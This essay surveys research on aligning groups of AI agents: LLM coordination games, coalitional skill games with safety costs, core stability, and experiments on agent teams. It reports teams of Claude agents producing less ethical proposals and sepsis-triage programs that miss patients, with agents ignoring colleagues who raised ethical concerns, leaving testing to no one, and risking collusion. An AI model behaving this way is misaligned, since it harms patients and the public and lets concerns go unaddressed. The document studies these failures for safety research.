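On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated the first agent 3.72 for how well it matched their chosen style, and the second, which was trained to do the opposite, 1.56. The explanations clearly steered the agent, but the second agent was easy to outperform, and ten people is a small sample. The method suits Bullard's concern about people's time because, in a separate test with styles the researchers had defined, a conventional classifier needed hundreds more labelled examples to match the accuracy GPT-3 achieved with three. Researchers have since extended the idea. The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes systems in which a language model scores behaviour directly, as here, and others in which it writes the program that does the scoring.

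### Language models meeting for the first time

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing English is enough for agents to coordinate with strangers. They used nine small coordination problems and examined one, the Cat and Dog game, most closely.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, guaranteeing a total of 5. Either player can end the game early, which earns the pair a point or less.

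"Light on" could mean cat or dog, and neither convention is better because, in the terms of Bullard's papers, the signals take equal effort to send and the meanings are equally common. Signalling is better than removing the wall only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob will read the light as she intends. With a stranger, she has no grounds for that confidence, so she should remove the wall.

Most of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither convention was inherently preferable, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought it natural for "on" to mean dog. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points even with a copy of itself as its partner.

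The researchers also asked five models to write programs that play both roles, and told them the programs would play with strangers. They then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another. The table gives the average scores and the effect of an added instruction described below.

| | Both halves of one program | Separate runs of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
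| Told to avoid arbitrary conventions | 5.50 | 4.55 | 4.46 |

Without the instruction, programs written by different models did slightly worse than random guessing, which would average 0. Some paired the light being on with the cat because both came first in their lists. Others treated the light as a binary digit, so "off" was 0 and stood for the cat. Alphabetical order is no safer, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

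More capable models are not reliably better at this. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort, but did so 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6% to 11%, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B nearly always made the safe choice of removing it. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in 75% of games, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy, even though the copies had no consistent convention to rely on.

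Shared language can help when it makes one option stand out. In a similar game with a safe choice worth 8 points, the labels had an obvious alphabetical pairing, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10. If Alice could send Bob a sentence, she would write "cat". The problem remains when agents must coordinate through actions or crude signals. Hayler and colleagues mention two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each yielding to the other.

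They call the instruction in the table a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that independent developers could agree to give their agents. It tells an agent to avoid any signal whose meaning could be swapped for another without loss, which is close to the principle behind other-play. In another test of the Cat and Dog game, four models chose their moves directly, and every pairing scored 5 in all five of its games.

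The same caution can lower scores. In the game with the obvious alphabetical pairing, the instruction reduced the average across different models from 9.53 to 7.10. In a ten-round game where players had time to establish a code, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points with a copy of itself. With the instruction, it took the safe choice every round and scored 50.

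## Bullard's case that alignment must cover groups of agents

The 2020 agenda treated alignment as a problem between one person and one machine, and cooperation as a separate problem. Bullard connected the two in a short talk at the Singapore Alignment Workshop in April 2025. FAR.AI, the AI safety organization that ran the workshop, dates the event to 23 April on its page *Singapore Alignment Workshop* (2025) but lists her talk under 22 April.

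Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, began with artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system at least as capable as people at most tasks. She pointed out that researchers usually define it by what a single agent can do, although much of the ability in nature belongs to groups. Ants form bridges for other ants to cross, and immune cells attack a cancer cell together. Construction workers also achieve more as a group, but they follow an architect's plan, while the ants' ability emerges without one.

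She then asked how to align a highly capable group whose members have different skills and may have several objectives to satisfy. If a group can do things that none of its members can, testing each member alone will miss those abilities. That is a good reason to study groups, but it doesn't show that well-behaved agents will form a badly behaved group.

### Dividing agents into teams

Bullard offered coalitional skill games as a framework, which Bachrach and Rosenschein (2008) introduced in *Coalitional skill games*. In these games, each agent has certain skills and each task requires certain skills. A coalition, a group of agents that act together, can perform a task if its members have all the required skills between them. The value *v*(*S*) of a coalition *S* is the total reward for all the tasks it can perform.

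In this invented example, which is not Bullard's, there are three kinds of job. Agent A can do plumbing, B can tile, C can paint, and D can tile and paint.

| Job | Skills required | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a bathroom | Plumbing, tiling | 4 |
| Paint a bedroom | Painting | 1 |
| Refit a kitchen | Tiling, painting | 3 |

If all four work alone, A and B cannot finish any job. C can paint a bedroom for 1, and D can paint a bedroom and refit a kitchen for 4, so the total is 5. As one large team, they can do all three jobs and earn 8. But if A teams up with D, and B with C, the first pair has all three skills and earns 8. The second pair can do the bedroom and the kitchen and earns 4, bringing the total to 12.

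Bullard's own example also had three tasks and followed the same pattern. Agents working alone could do only one of them and left many of their skills unused. One large team did somewhat better, and a good division into teams did better still.

Finding the best division is harder with more agents. There are 15 ways to divide four agents into teams, but 115,975 to divide ten. Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, proved that a computer can still find the best division in polynomial time if the number of skills is fixed, because agents with the same skills are interchangeable.

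The gain from splitting up depends on the assumption that each team earns the reward for every job it can do, even if another team does the same job. In the example, both pairs paint a bedroom and refit a kitchen, and the repeat jobs account for the extra 4 points. If there is only one bathroom, one bedroom and one kitchen, the two pairs earn 8 between them, the same as the large team. No division can beat the large team in that case, because the large team has every skill a smaller team could have. Splitting up is therefore better in the model when there is plenty of similar work, but Bullard's examples of a building and a bridge of ants are closer to a single large project.

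### Safety as a cost

Bullard suggested adding a safety penalty and weighing it against the value of the tasks. Suppose every pair of teammates might interact harmfully, and this risk subtracts a fixed number of points per pair. The table shows the totals for some possible divisions.

| Teams | Pairs of teammates | No safety cost | Cost of 1 per pair | Cost of 5 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
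| AB, with C and D alone | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| AD and BC | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| ABC, with D alone | 3 | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| One large team | 6 | 8 | 2 | −22 |

With no safety cost, ABC and D do as well as the two pairs. The two pairs are the best choice at any cost above zero and below 3 per pair. Between 3 and 4, having just one pair is best, and above 4, everyone should work alone. A safety cost can also justify splitting up when each job pays only once. A and B can then fit the bathroom while D does the rest. At a cost of 1 per pair, this earns 7, while the large team earns 2.

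So the best division depends on a number the designer has to supply. A flat penalty per pair is also crude, because the danger may come from a particular combination of skills. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three narrow systems, for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesizing chemicals, which might together design a dangerous compound that none could design alone.

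A skill game could represent this by giving the dangerous task a large negative reward, so that the best division keeps the three systems apart. Bachrach, Meir and colleagues show in *Coalitional Structure Generation in Skill Games* that skill games can represent any assignment of values to coalitions. But the designer would have to know those values, and listing every dangerous combination in advance would be most of the safety work.

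It also matters who is harmed. If each pair causes 5 points of harm, everyone should work alone. But if the harm falls on outsiders, A and D still earn 8 together and only 4 apart, so they gain by teaming up.

### Whether agents would stay in their teams

The best division in theory may not last if some agents could do better by leaving. Economists study this using the core. A way of sharing a group's earnings is in the core if every possible subgroup receives at least as much as it could earn by itself. If agent *i* receives *p*ᵢ, the payments must add up to what the whole group earns, and the members of every coalition *S* must together receive at least *v*(*S*), the amount *S* could earn by itself.

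Leaving safety costs aside, the large team in the example earns 8 points. A and D could earn 8 by leaving together, and B and C could earn 4. Keeping both pairs would take 12 points, so no division of the 8 is stable and the core is empty. The division closest to stable gives A 4 points, B and C 1 each, and D 2. Each pair then gets 2 points less than it could earn by leaving, and no other division makes the largest shortfall smaller. The team would hold together only if a breakaway group lost at least 2 points by leaving.

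The two pairs can be stable if A and D take 4 points each and B and C take 2 each. D could earn 4 alone, so D won't accept less. If A received less than 4, A could join B and C, and the three of them would earn 8, which is more than their current total. The most productive division can therefore last, but only if A and D share their earnings equally.

Bullard co-wrote *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on computing such arrangements. Its 14 authors also include Bachrach and Kate Larson, who both co-wrote the 2020 agenda. The paper addresses the problem that the core sets a condition for every possible coalition, and 100 agents can form more than 10³⁰ coalitions. Previous methods solve large linear programs, which takes a long time even if they use only a sample of the conditions.

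The new methods adjust the payments step by step. The simplest starts with equal payments and checks one coalition at a time. If a coalition receives too little, the algorithm raises its members' payments equally until they have enough, then lowers everyone's payments equally to restore the original total. In the example, suppose each coalition is allowed a shortfall of 2 points. Everyone starts with 2. A and D together receive 4 but need 6, so each gains 1 point. This raises the total from 8 to 10, so everyone loses half a point, leaving A and D with 2.5 each and B and C with 1.5 each. Gemp and colleagues show that repeating this over all the coalitions leads to an acceptable arrangement if one exists. The version they tested uses random samples of coalitions and also looks for the smallest allowed shortfall that works.

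They applied it to voting games and to explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, where the "agents" are pieces of input data. The paper makes stability easier to calculate, but a stable group isn't necessarily an aligned one. If four companies fix prices and none can gain by leaving, their cartel is stable but bad for their customers. The 2020 agenda had already listed collusion as a danger of better cooperation.

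### Whether aligned agents make an aligned group

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test what they describe as a natural expectation, that a group of well-aligned agents needs no further alignment. On this view, agents trained to behave ethically might discuss problems, review each other's work and keep each other honest. A more ambitious argument for putting individual alignment first is that agents that serve their owners well could help to work out better ways of cooperating, because their owners would benefit.

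Hammond and colleagues disagree, arguing that even capable agents, each aligned with its owner, can produce disastrous results together, however similar their objectives are. The prisoner's dilemma is a simple case, since each player's agent serves that player's interests by defecting. Their report distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion between agents that ought to compete. It also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including private information, feedback loops and difficulty making credible promises.

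They are more cautious about groups that develop goals of their own, the risk closest to Bullard's example of the ants. They call the discussion quite speculative. This risk is the only one they present without a case study, and they knew of no examples of such collective agency among advanced AI agents.

In experiments published in 2026, Shen and colleagues studied groups of agents that share a goal and work for a single client. The rival view should do best here, because there are no competing owners. They gave Claude models two software tasks and ten consulting assignments based on cases in which US regulators had acted against companies. In one assignment, a regional bank wanted to increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending.

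With Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better than single agents but scored lower on ethics. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. But when the researchers removed refusals from the consulting results, the gap fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 on a seven-point scale. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical. In the transcripts, one way this happened was that some agents raised ethical concerns by email, and their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them.

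The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Treatment of sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |

These results give the rival view some support, since in two cases a better model nearly eliminated the gap without any change to the team. Shen and colleagues also found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

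Later models did not continue the improvement. For *Aligning AI Teams*, researchers again had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had one project manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those written by a single agent. In a test group with 28 sepsis patients, the teams' programs would miss about 17 more. Yet on the news task, the same model had the smallest gap of the five tested, at 3 points.

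The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

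Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought the teams close to the single agents' level of safety on nearly every model, without retraining.

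Skill games with positive rewards leave out this kind of failure. In these games, a coalition's value depends on its members' pooled skills, so adding a member can never reduce what the group achieves. Every coder on the sepsis teams had the skill to test the whole program, but often nobody did because testing was not part of anyone's assignment.

A defender of the rival view could reply that a truly aligned agent would have tested the program anyway. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that alignment guarantees safety, but he concedes that none of the studies he reviews shows that the agents were perfectly aligned. However, if every failure by a group counts as proof that its members were not really aligned, testing a model on its own cannot establish that it is aligned. Developers would still have to test groups, as Bullard's argument implies.

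Großmann also raises a difficulty for Bullard's approach. A group that passes its tests will then deal with other groups, people and institutions, and the same question will arise. He concludes that alignment has to be re-established at each level. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that a model's behaviour alone is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave. Better individual alignment can still help, as it did with Opus 4.5.

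### Teams made of copies

Bullard asked about agents with different skills, but the teams in these experiments ran on copies of a single model. AI systems are easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues point out, so such teams could become very large.

In the basic skill game, copies of the same agent have no reason to team up. Four copies of agent D, who can tile and paint, earn 4 points each if they work alone, for a total of 16. As one team they earn only 4, because a second tiler adds nothing to the team's skills. *It's Not Whom You Know* (2019) extends the game so that a task can require the same skill more than once. If a large kitchen needs two tilers, two copies of D can do a job that one copy can't.

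Copies can also have different roles. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a search for software vulnerabilities in which agents reviewed each other's findings and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. The coordinated Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities. In the sepsis experiment, the manager could read files but not write them, and each coder worked on a different part of the program. The important differences there were in instructions and authority, which a list of skills doesn't capture. Bullard's question about aligning a group therefore applies to copies too, but her emphasis on different skills explains less about how such a group goes wrong.

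Copies may also make the same mistakes. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents trained in the same way may not fail independently. Suppose a reviewer misses one dangerous flaw in ten. Two independent reviewers would together miss only one in a hundred, but two copies with the same blind spots would still miss one in ten.

Even identical agents can reach a result that none of them would have chosen alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports experiments in which groups of 24 copies of a language model had to settle on one of two words. It compares each model's initial preference with the outcome of 1,000 runs. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference, but with some models and word pairs the group settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured.
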